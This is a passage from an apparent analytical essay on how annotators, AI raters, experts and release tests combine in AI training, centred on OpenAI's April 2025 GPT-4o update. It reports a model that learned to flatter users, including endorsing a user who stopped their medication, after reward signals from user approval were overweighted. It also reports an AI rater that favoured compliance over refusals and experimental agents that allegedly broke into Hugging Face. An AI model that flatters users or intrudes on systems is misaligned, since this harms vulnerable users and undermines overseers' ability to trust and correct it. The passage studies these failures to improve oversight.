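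A second objection is that some minority votes are wrong. If the three people who voted for C clicked without reading, a soft label would treat their carelessness as a real opinion. That is a good reason to look for slips first and keep only the disagreement that remains, but not to discard votes for being unusual. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models from a set with a limited loss of accuracy, but they define "extreme" as far from what most people prefer. If most lay reviewers like confident timetables, a reward model that matches a pharmacist's judgment could count as extreme.

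Safety rules raise a different problem, because users and staff need to know which requests will be refused. Zhang and colleagues mention one consistent policy, which is to refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This policy becomes stricter as reviewers are added. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a panel of three will block 14% of them and a panel of ten will block 40%. A rule based on a fixed share of votes or a specialist's verdict is more stable.

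Developers who adopt a firm rule also have to check that their tests don't give models lower scores for following it. Zhang and colleagues had an AI rater judge pairs of responses where people disagreed about refusing, and it chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A company that used that rater's scores to pick its next model could end up with one that doesn't follow the company's safety rule, even though nobody decided to drop the rule.

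Designers can set a firm line and still keep a record of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics, though they warn that overusing refusals makes a model less useful. The recorded disagreement can help designers decide where to draw the line, and they have a reason to reconsider it if many specialists keep dissenting afterward.

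### Records that let a reviewer reopen a case

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare disagreement among annotators to disagreement on a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissents. Later judges can read why the minority disagreed, and sometimes come to agree with it. Xu and colleagues want developers to keep and release each annotator's labels for the same reason.

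Averaging reviewers' scores hides how much they disagreed. The first release of the HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, gave only the mean of each response's scores, so a 3 could come from three people who all gave a 3, or from people who gave 1, 3 and 5. The release also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Because the individual judgments for HelpSteer2 and the other dataset had been kept, Zhang and colleagues could study the causes of disagreement without collecting new ones.

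For the dispute between B and C, a later reviewer would need:

- the full prompt and both answers, exactly as the reviewers saw them
- each person's vote and reason, from before and after any discussion, under a code that shows their qualifications without their name
- the version of the guidelines in force, and the question the reviewers had to answer
- the rule for combining votes, and the name or role of whoever made the final decision, with their reasons
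- any fact that was missing, such as the drug or the dose
- the training sets and model versions that used the label

The developer should also record what would reopen the case, such as new medical guidance on tapering or a change in the policy on dosage information. If new guidance a year later supports the three reviewers who chose C, a reviewer can use these records to see that the other seven relied on a rule that no longer applies, find the other labels that depended on it, and send those back for review too.

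## Combining the layers into a decision, and the GPT-4o case

Annotators, AI raters, experts and users judge the same model and often reach different conclusions. Someone has to combine their findings twice, first into a reward for training and later into a decision about whether to release the model. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case in which the findings conflicted and the company made the wrong choice.

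### Weights, evidence and vetoes

In training, developers usually combine findings as a weighted sum. With a main reward and a second one based on users' feedback, which has weight *w*, the total for a response is

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user-feedback reward

Suppose a user writes that she has stopped taking her antidepressant and feels wonderful. A candid reply urging her to call her doctor scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on user feedback. A reply congratulating her scores 0.4 on the main reward and 1.0 on user feedback. If *w* is 0.2, the candid reply has the higher combined score, 0.80 to 0.52, but the congratulatory reply scores higher when *w* is above 0.375.

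Several small changes can therefore cause harm together even if none does alone. If the developer adds two new signals with a weight of 0.2 each, and both favour agreement, the main reward keeps a weight of only 0.6. The congratulations then score higher, by 0.64 to 0.60, although a team testing either signal separately would have found nothing wrong. The range of the scores matters as much as the weights. A user-feedback reward that ran from 0 to 10 would decide this case even with a weight of 0.2.

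Before release, the developer can combine findings in a similar way. Suppose a model scores 90 on automated tests, 85 with users and 40 with expert testers, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Its total is 78, so it passes if the pass mark is 70. It would still just pass if the experts had given it 0.

Another option is to ask what each finding is evidence of. Companies often run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. If 55% of 10,000 users prefer the new version, the margin of error is about 1 point, so users almost certainly do prefer it. But they might prefer it because it flatters them, and a larger sample would not rule that out.

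The unease of a few experts can be more informative than users' approval. Suppose that 20 of 200 updates are harmfully flattering, and that users like these as much as the other 180. Experts feel that something is wrong with 12 of the 20 flattering updates and 27 of the 180 sound ones. An update that worries them then has a 31% chance of being faulty (12 of 39), compared with 5% for one that doesn't (8 of 161). Most of their objections are mistaken, but holding back the updates they object to is still worthwhile if releasing a faulty one does more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a sound one (27/12).

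Under a veto, one layer's objection is enough to stop the release, whatever the others found.

| Rule | Result when many users are pleased and a few experts are uneasy |
|---|---|
| Weighted rewards in training | Training moves toward what users like, unless someone has already turned the experts' concern into a reward |
| Weighted release score | The model is likely to pass, because the experts' share of the score is small |
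| Weighing the evidence | The decision depends on how often such unease proves right and on the cost of each mistake |
| Expert veto | The model waits until the experts withdraw their objection |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices for some time. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduced a *Wall Street Journal* report on this training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and recorded which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

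*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

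Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He adds that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest reward available. This claim is too strong, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but a model can probably earn a thumbs-up more easily with a compliment than with a correct answer to a hard question.

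*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how the company chose the version of GPT-4o it released. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

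OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before users see it, also looked good. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Staff who knew the Model Spec well also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, reviewers had identified the fault but could not stop the release.

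Either way, the decision-makers had received a warning. They launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more serious example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking their medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

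The rollback did not fully solve the problem because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Families of some users later sued over GPT-4o's effects.

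### Which layer failed at which step

| Step | What the layer covered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and more | The new signals together weakened the main reward |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | No test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | These tests could block a launch, but flattery of ordinary users was outside their scope |
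| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | They noticed something but had no measurement and no veto |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | It measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded |
| Launch decision | All of these findings | The company put users' approval above the testers' doubts |
| Monitoring after launch | Feedback and complaints from the public | It worked, but only once the update had reached everyone |

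The A/B test is the most instructive failure because it appeared to succeed. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to evaluate it. A favourable result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering, so it should have counted for little as independent evidence.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He writes that odd-feeling models are common and that it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong with them. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and says researchers learn to trust what they can measure. He also rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, and wonders whether it was a better assistant for most tasks and bad only for personal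 reflection and debate.

Both may be right. The decision-makers gave the warning too little weight, but they would have found it much harder to dismiss if a sycophancy test had measured the problem.

### Why a second layer may add little

The update passed several checks, which sounds safer than passing one. How much safer depends on whether the checks miss the same faults.

If two layers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that a tenth of all faults are invisible to both layers. To miss 20% overall, each layer must miss one in nine of the remaining faults, since 10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20%. The share that gets past both is then

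10% + 90% × (1/9)² = 11.1%

Each layer is exactly as good as before, but nearly three times as many faults get through. Adding more layers with the same blind spot hardly helps:

| Number of layers | Faults that get through if misses are independent | Faults that get through if a tenth are invisible to every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

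A narrow check aimed at the blind spot does much better than another general layer. Suppose the third layer catches half of the faults that are invisible to the first two, and nothing else. It misses 95% of all faults, but it cuts the share that gets through from 11.1% to 6.1%. A general layer that misses only 20% of all faults would cut that share to 10.1%. In April 2025, a sycophancy test would have been such a narrow check.

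Comparing the layers' findings won't reveal a shared blind spot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals turn up both times, and a developer could estimate the number of faults the same way from the findings of two layers. Suppose there are 100 faults, ten of which neither layer can detect, and each layer finds 80, with about 71 found by both. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 71, or about 90. The two layers have found 89 between them, so the developer would expect one more fault to remain. There are really 11, because the estimate leaves out the ten that neither layer can detect.

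A later check may also make earlier reviewers less careful. An annotator who knows that an expert will see the case has less reason to spend ten minutes on it, and the expert may assume that the annotator has caught anything obvious. If both relax until each misses 35% of faults, two independent layers let through 12% of faults instead of 4%. If each misses 45%, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer.

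How much reviewers in AI training relax when they expect a later check is an open question. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments in which people accepted an AI model's wrong answers, but those people were deferring to an earlier judgment, not relying on a later one. A developer could measure the effect by planting known faults in two batches of work and telling reviewers that nobody will check one of the batches after them.

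### Making layers fail differently

Layers are less likely to miss the same problem if they work from different information. A rater who sees one reply at a time can't notice that a chatbot has agreed with everything a user has said for an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on a model's safety tests, describes conversations in which simulated users kept responding to the model's replies. OpenAI judged every reply.

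Different methods help too, especially if the developer keeps the test separate from the training. This separation was less clear when OpenAI trained GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, then reported much lower sycophancy in its tests. The drop is probably real, but a model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn forms of flattery that the score doesn't register. If the tests rely on a similar score, they will miss those forms as well. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that such training could make sycophancy harder for users to notice and so more dangerous in the longer term, even though less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now.

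OpenAI guarded against this problem in parts of its testing for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It built several alignment evaluations only after training had finished. In one set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in the model's training.

Incentives can also lead people in different layers to miss the same problems. A product team with a target for daily users has a reason to see a rise in use as proof of a better model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers who share that target, or whose manager does, may talk themselves out of a vague doubt. It helps if their pay and standing don't depend on the launch date.

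Reporting lines determine whether a remaining doubt reaches anyone who can act on it. If testers report to the person responsible for the launch, their objections have to pass through someone with a strong reason to play them down. Testers should be able to explain their objections, in their own words, to whoever makes the final decision.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and be open about known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus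 on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

By August 2025, OpenAI was testing for sycophancy and reported scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The company was therefore using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as approval.

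In October OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard release tests. According to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on both topics in offline tests, though better than the August one. Early A/B measurements suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, neither with much statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed these results and released the model. The disclosure kept the promise of openness, but a test can't block a launch unless somebody has decided in advance what result is bad enough to stop it.

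In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. The tests used 596 prompts for 225 separate points, on average fewer than three each, which is too few to show much about any single behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also got the highest score, 89%. It may have favoured answers like its own.

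OpenAI checked A/B tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, for undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and found no increase. The card's safety results don't include a separate sycophancy score, so outsiders can't compare the model with GPT-5 on that measure. The clearest example of a veto, which concerns a different danger, is OpenAI's requirement that GPT-6 Astra pass alignment evaluations before employees could widely use it as a coding agent.

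User feedback remains part of training. According to the article that Low reproduced, Altman asked in a December 2025 memo for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena. The company told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing ChatGPT's willingness to disagree with users, so the company seems to regard the work as unfinished.

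OpenAI has clearly added tests, but it is harder to tell whether the company would now block a launch because a few testers felt uneasy, since a blocked launch leaves little public evidence.

### How much power to give the experts

A company can easily set aside advice from people who have no veto. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced outside specialists who advise the company, and stated that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. The council's members soon unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was also classifying about 12% of minors as adults.

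Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI carried on with the work and, when it postponed the launch in March 2026, said it wanted to focus on higher priorities. The council's objection may have contributed to the delay, but the company didn't give it as the reason.

The most obvious drawback of a strong veto is delay. In the example of 200 updates, experts with a veto would stop 12 faulty updates and 27 sound ones, some of which might contain urgent fixes.

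Experts with a veto may also make models too cautious. It is safer for a specialist to object, because people notice when one approves a harmful model but hardly anyone notices when one blocks a useful model. Developers can counter this by measuring both kinds of error. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested how often the model handled harmful requests safely and how helpful it was with legitimate ones, and reported improvement on both.

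It also isn't obvious that a handful of specialists chosen by a company should decide how warm a chatbot may be with hundreds of millions of adults. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman restored the old model for paying customers, but a panel of clinicians might have refused to do so. The choice of panel would matter too, since specialists can disagree as sharply as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

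A temporary hold avoids much of this. Any qualified tester could stop a launch for, say, a week by describing the behaviour that worries them. Staff would use the week to build a rough test for it, and the decision-maker could release the model only after seeing the result and giving written reasons. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests in April 2025, so a week might well have been enough. Each of the 27 sound updates in the example would be delayed by a week at most. Developers could then reserve a full veto for narrower questions on which specialists largely agree and mistakes are hard to undo, such as whether a model gives dangerous instructions for stopping a drug.

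Developers should also record every objection and what became of it. The figures of 12 and 27 are invented, and without its own figures a company can't tell whether it is listening to its testers too little or too much.

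## Who answers for an error

Suppose the finished chatbot tells a user to come off her antidepressant over two weeks. She follows the timetable and ends up in hospital with severe withdrawal symptoms. People who ask who was responsible may mean who helped cause the answer, whose job it was to prevent it, or who must now explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. Only the last is accountability, and the accountable person need not have made the mistake. The annotator who preferred the confident timetable during training helped cause the answer, but nobody had asked her to judge doses. The executive who approved the release never saw her comparison, but still has to answer for what the model does.

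| | Contribution to the answer | Assigned task | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Preferred the timetable | Rate attentively, flag concerns | Their honesty and attention |
| Staffing vendor | Gave medical tasks to lay people on a short timer | Supply competent raters | Recruitment, training and any working conditions it controls |
| Expert | Corrected one label and never saw similar ones | Catch medical errors in the cases she receives | Her own verdicts |
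| Training team | Combined the rewards in a way that favoured confidence | Build sound data and rewards | The data, the weights and the checks on both |
| Release decision-maker | Approved the model on an average medical score | Keep harmful models from users | The release, and whether the other layers had the time, information and power to do their jobs |

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly or could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that ignores what the person knew and could have changed. He also rejected blaming everyone equally,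 because that obscures who was most at fault.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined who is accountable when software causes harm. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and weak testing all contributed. Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because a company can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

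Many people contribute to annotation. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, the reward gap that fits their votes is 0.995. Without any one of those 73 votes it would be 0.981, and the preference would reverse only if 47 of them were removed. Each annotator can truthfully say that the model would have learned the same preference without them. The staffing vendor can add that it followed the client's instructions, and the training team that it used the labels it received.

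### The moral crumple zone

One person can get the blame for an error that many people are responsible for. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a startled crew in control. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux gives the similar example of two Boeing crashes. People blamed the pilots until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

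The annotator is an obvious candidate for blame, since she made a recorded choice and it was wrong. But unlike a pilot, she is anonymous and months away from the harm, so the public will hardly ever blame her by name. Any blame she does take comes through the vendor's quality system, as a lower score or a lost job, while the short timer and vague guideline she worked under stay in place.

An expert can also protect the company by lending it her reputation. When a developer announces that clinicians helped improve a model, users may assume that clinicians approved the answer in front of them. The pharmacist may have seen 200 cases, none of them about tapering, and had no say over the release.

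### Tracing one answer backwards

An investigation of the antidepressant answer would start with the conversation and work back towards the labels. Each step would depend on records kept at the time.

| Step | Record needed | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Conversation, model version, system prompt | Whether the model gives this timetable regularly or gave it once by chance |
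| The release | Sign-off, with a name, the evidence considered and any objections | Whether anyone knew how the model handled tapering |
| The training run | Data mixture, weight of each reward, saved reward models | Which rewards favour the timetable over the cautious answer |
| The labels | Each label, with a code for the rater, their qualifications and the time they took | Whether the preference came from many raters or from one badly trained team |
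| The instructions | Version of the guideline or rubric in force | Whether raters were following a bad rule or ignoring a good one |
| The overrides | Who changed a label, when and why, and which datasets received the change | Whether an expert's correction ever reached the model |

Suppose the investigators ask the model the same question 20 times and get a two-week timetable 14 times, so the answer is a recurring one. One reward model scores the timetable well above the cautious answer. Its training data includes 300 comparisons about stopping a medicine, and in 210 of them the annotators chose the more specific answer, following their guideline. A pharmacist overturned 12 of these labels. Her corrections went into the vendor's database a week after the training team had copied the data, and nobody was responsible for forwarding them. The sign-off cites an average medical score of 91, from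 a test with no questions about tapering.

The clearest faults are a bad guideline and a missing handover, and the people who designed the process are responsible for both. Nobody in this story disobeyed an instruction or did careless work. An investigator who had only the labels would have found 210 annotators' choices to criticise and missed both faults.

### Why the trail often ends at the reward

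Even complete records may not clearly show who is responsible for an error, because training adds the reward signals together. In the earlier example of a user who has stopped taking her antidepressant and feels wonderful, the candid reply scored 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on user feedback, and the congratulatory reply scored 0.4 and 1.0. Suppose several teams each add a signal that behaves like user feedback, each with a weight of 0.2 taken from the main reward.

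| New signals | Candid reply | Congratulatory reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Courts and philosophers often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a given act. With two new signals, removing either one restores the candid reply, so both teams caused the flattery, although neither signal would have done so alone. With three, removing any one still leaves the flattering reply ahead, so no team counts as a cause under this test. One could divide the effect equally among the three teams, but that would measure contribution, not fault. The fault lies with whoever approved the combination without testing it.

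Developers could measure the effect of each change by retraining the model without it, but ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, and each training run is expensive. OpenAI routinely tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model. Four days after it began rolling back the April 2025 GPT-4o update, it published an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". It also said that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI had access to all the internal records. Outsiders had far less information, because the company had not actively announced the update and later admitted that its release notes contained too little detail.

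### Tools for tracing behaviour to data

Influence functions offer a cheaper way to estimate the effect of training data. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L describes how the example tends to change the model's parameters, H describes how strongly the rest of the training data counteracts that change, and ∇f describes how the behaviour in question varies with the parameters. The method avoids retraining, but for a large model H is so big that researchers have to approximate it.

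In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to the text-prediction stage of training, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over a great many training texts. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with annotation. It applied the method to reward models and could identify labels biased towards long or sycophantic answers, using a small set of trusted comparisons.

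A developer could use this method to find the batch of labels that led a reward model to score confident timetables highly. It is less useful in the next stage, when the language model is trained on its own answers and each round of training changes the answers that follow. It also can't identify who was at fault. The most influential label may come from a careful annotator who correctly applied a bad guideline, and in that case the result is a reason to review the guideline rather than discipline the annotator.

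### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of this work directly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 10 and 14.

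| Rule | Does it reach training? | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10: data governance for high-risk systems | Yes, including annotation and labeling | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 14: human oversight of high-risk systems | No. It concerns people who oversee a system in use | The same dates |
| Article 53: general-purpose models | Yes, mainly through documentation | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
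| Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Partly, through testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The same dates as Article 53 |

Article 10 requires providers to manage data preparation, expressly including annotation and labeling, and to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article sets no minimum agreement between annotators, no time per task and no rule about when to ask an expert.

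Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Overseers in this sense include a doctor who checks a diagnostic system's advice, but not an annotator who rated the model's answers a year earlier.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing who answers for an error. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. That duty is also postponed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that high-risk systems for listed uses that are on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the requirements unless they are substantially modified later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

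None of these high-risk rules would normally cover the antidepressant conversation, because a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk whenever someone asks it about medicine. The rules for general-purpose models do cover the model behind the chatbot. Its developer must document how it trained the model, what it designed the model to optimise, where the data came from and how it was selected. It must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Only a regulator could therefore ask about a thumbs-up reward, because users and the rest of the public get just a summary of the training content.

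ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which the amendment did not change. The amendment also made the office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. According to Orrick, the office will receive serious incident reports about these systems, and the amendment clarifies its inspection powers.

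Developers of any AI model or system may now process sensitive personal data, such as health or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. A developer might use such data to learn whether annotators' ratings of religious content vary with their own religion. But it must restrict access, use pseudonyms and delete the data in good time, so the details may be gone when somebody wants to trace an old label.

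Poor records will soon carry another legal risk. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court can presume that the product was defective.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In the United States, these questions are reaching the courts through older law on defective products and negligence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about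 self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

In February 2026 a judge brought together his parents' case and 11 others in San Francisco. In a petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several of the families allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn users, and designed it to foster dependency through humanlike mannerisms, persistent memory and heightened sycophancy. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for coordination but did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

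Another pair of suits alleges that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o, and that the model reinforced his belief that family and friends wanted to kill him. According to the Daily Journal, the state case is mainly about his mother's death and the federal case about his own. OpenAI objected to facing both. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge let them continue side by side because their allegations differ, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

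By late July 2026, plaintiffs had filed about two dozen suits over suicides and other harm, and their lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Courts have so far ruled on where and how the cases will proceed, but not on whether GPT-4o was defective or caused a death.

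The suits also concern more than the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Raine died about two weeks before the update, and Soelberg more than three months after it. A court would have to examine GPT-4o's behaviour over a longer period, so OpenAI's admissions about one update would settle only part of the argument.

Strict product liability makes the problem of many hands less important for the families. They need to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not which employee, vendor or annotator made the mistake. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software partly for this reason. The order lists OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants in the coordinated cases, but no annotator or staffing vendor.

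More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a private case that closely resembles the antidepressant example, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

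The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* targets what a company does before release. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, broke its own internal policies and then withheld details of other incidents from investigators. If the state wins, a developer could face penalties for its conduct during training and testing even when no customer ever used the model.

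### Who has borne the consequences so far

Contractors have faced consequences much faster. Mercor removes contractors as soon as it confirms that they used AI, and one contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Reviewers who suspect someone because of, say, their punctuation may not tell them so, which makes a false accusation hard to contest. The Communications Workers of America found a median wage of $15 an hour among the US data workers it surveyed, so few of them could easily afford to lose the work.

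After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and did not blame the users who had clicked thumbs-up or the testers who had failed to name the problem. This puts accountability in the right place. The company also promised that someone would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions early. But it wrote "we" throughout and did not name who had made the launch decision or describe any consequence for them.

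The two cases differ because a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer knowingly breaks a clear rule, while OpenAI's managers seem to have misjudged conflicting evidence in good faith. A good argument against punishing honest misjudgments is that people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. Airlines and software companies often promise not to punish honest mistakes for this reason.

The same protection would make sense for annotators. A rater who reports that she has been misreading a guideline for a month lets the developer fix thousands of labels, but if the vendor scores her on accuracy, she has a reason to keep quiet. Consequences also seem to depend more on what a reviewer can detect than on the harm done. A contractor who chooses responses at random leaves less evidence than one who uses too many dashes, and if a manager halves everyone's time limit, the resulting bad labels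 appear under the annotators' names.

### Raising concerns, and the October 2026 dismissals

People in the lower layers often notice a problem first. Annotators usually work for a vendor, sometimes through several layers of contractors, and their contracts may forbid them to talk about the work. Cox had to grant his sources anonymity because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. An annotator who objects to a guideline may therefore have nobody to tell except the supervisor who enforces it.

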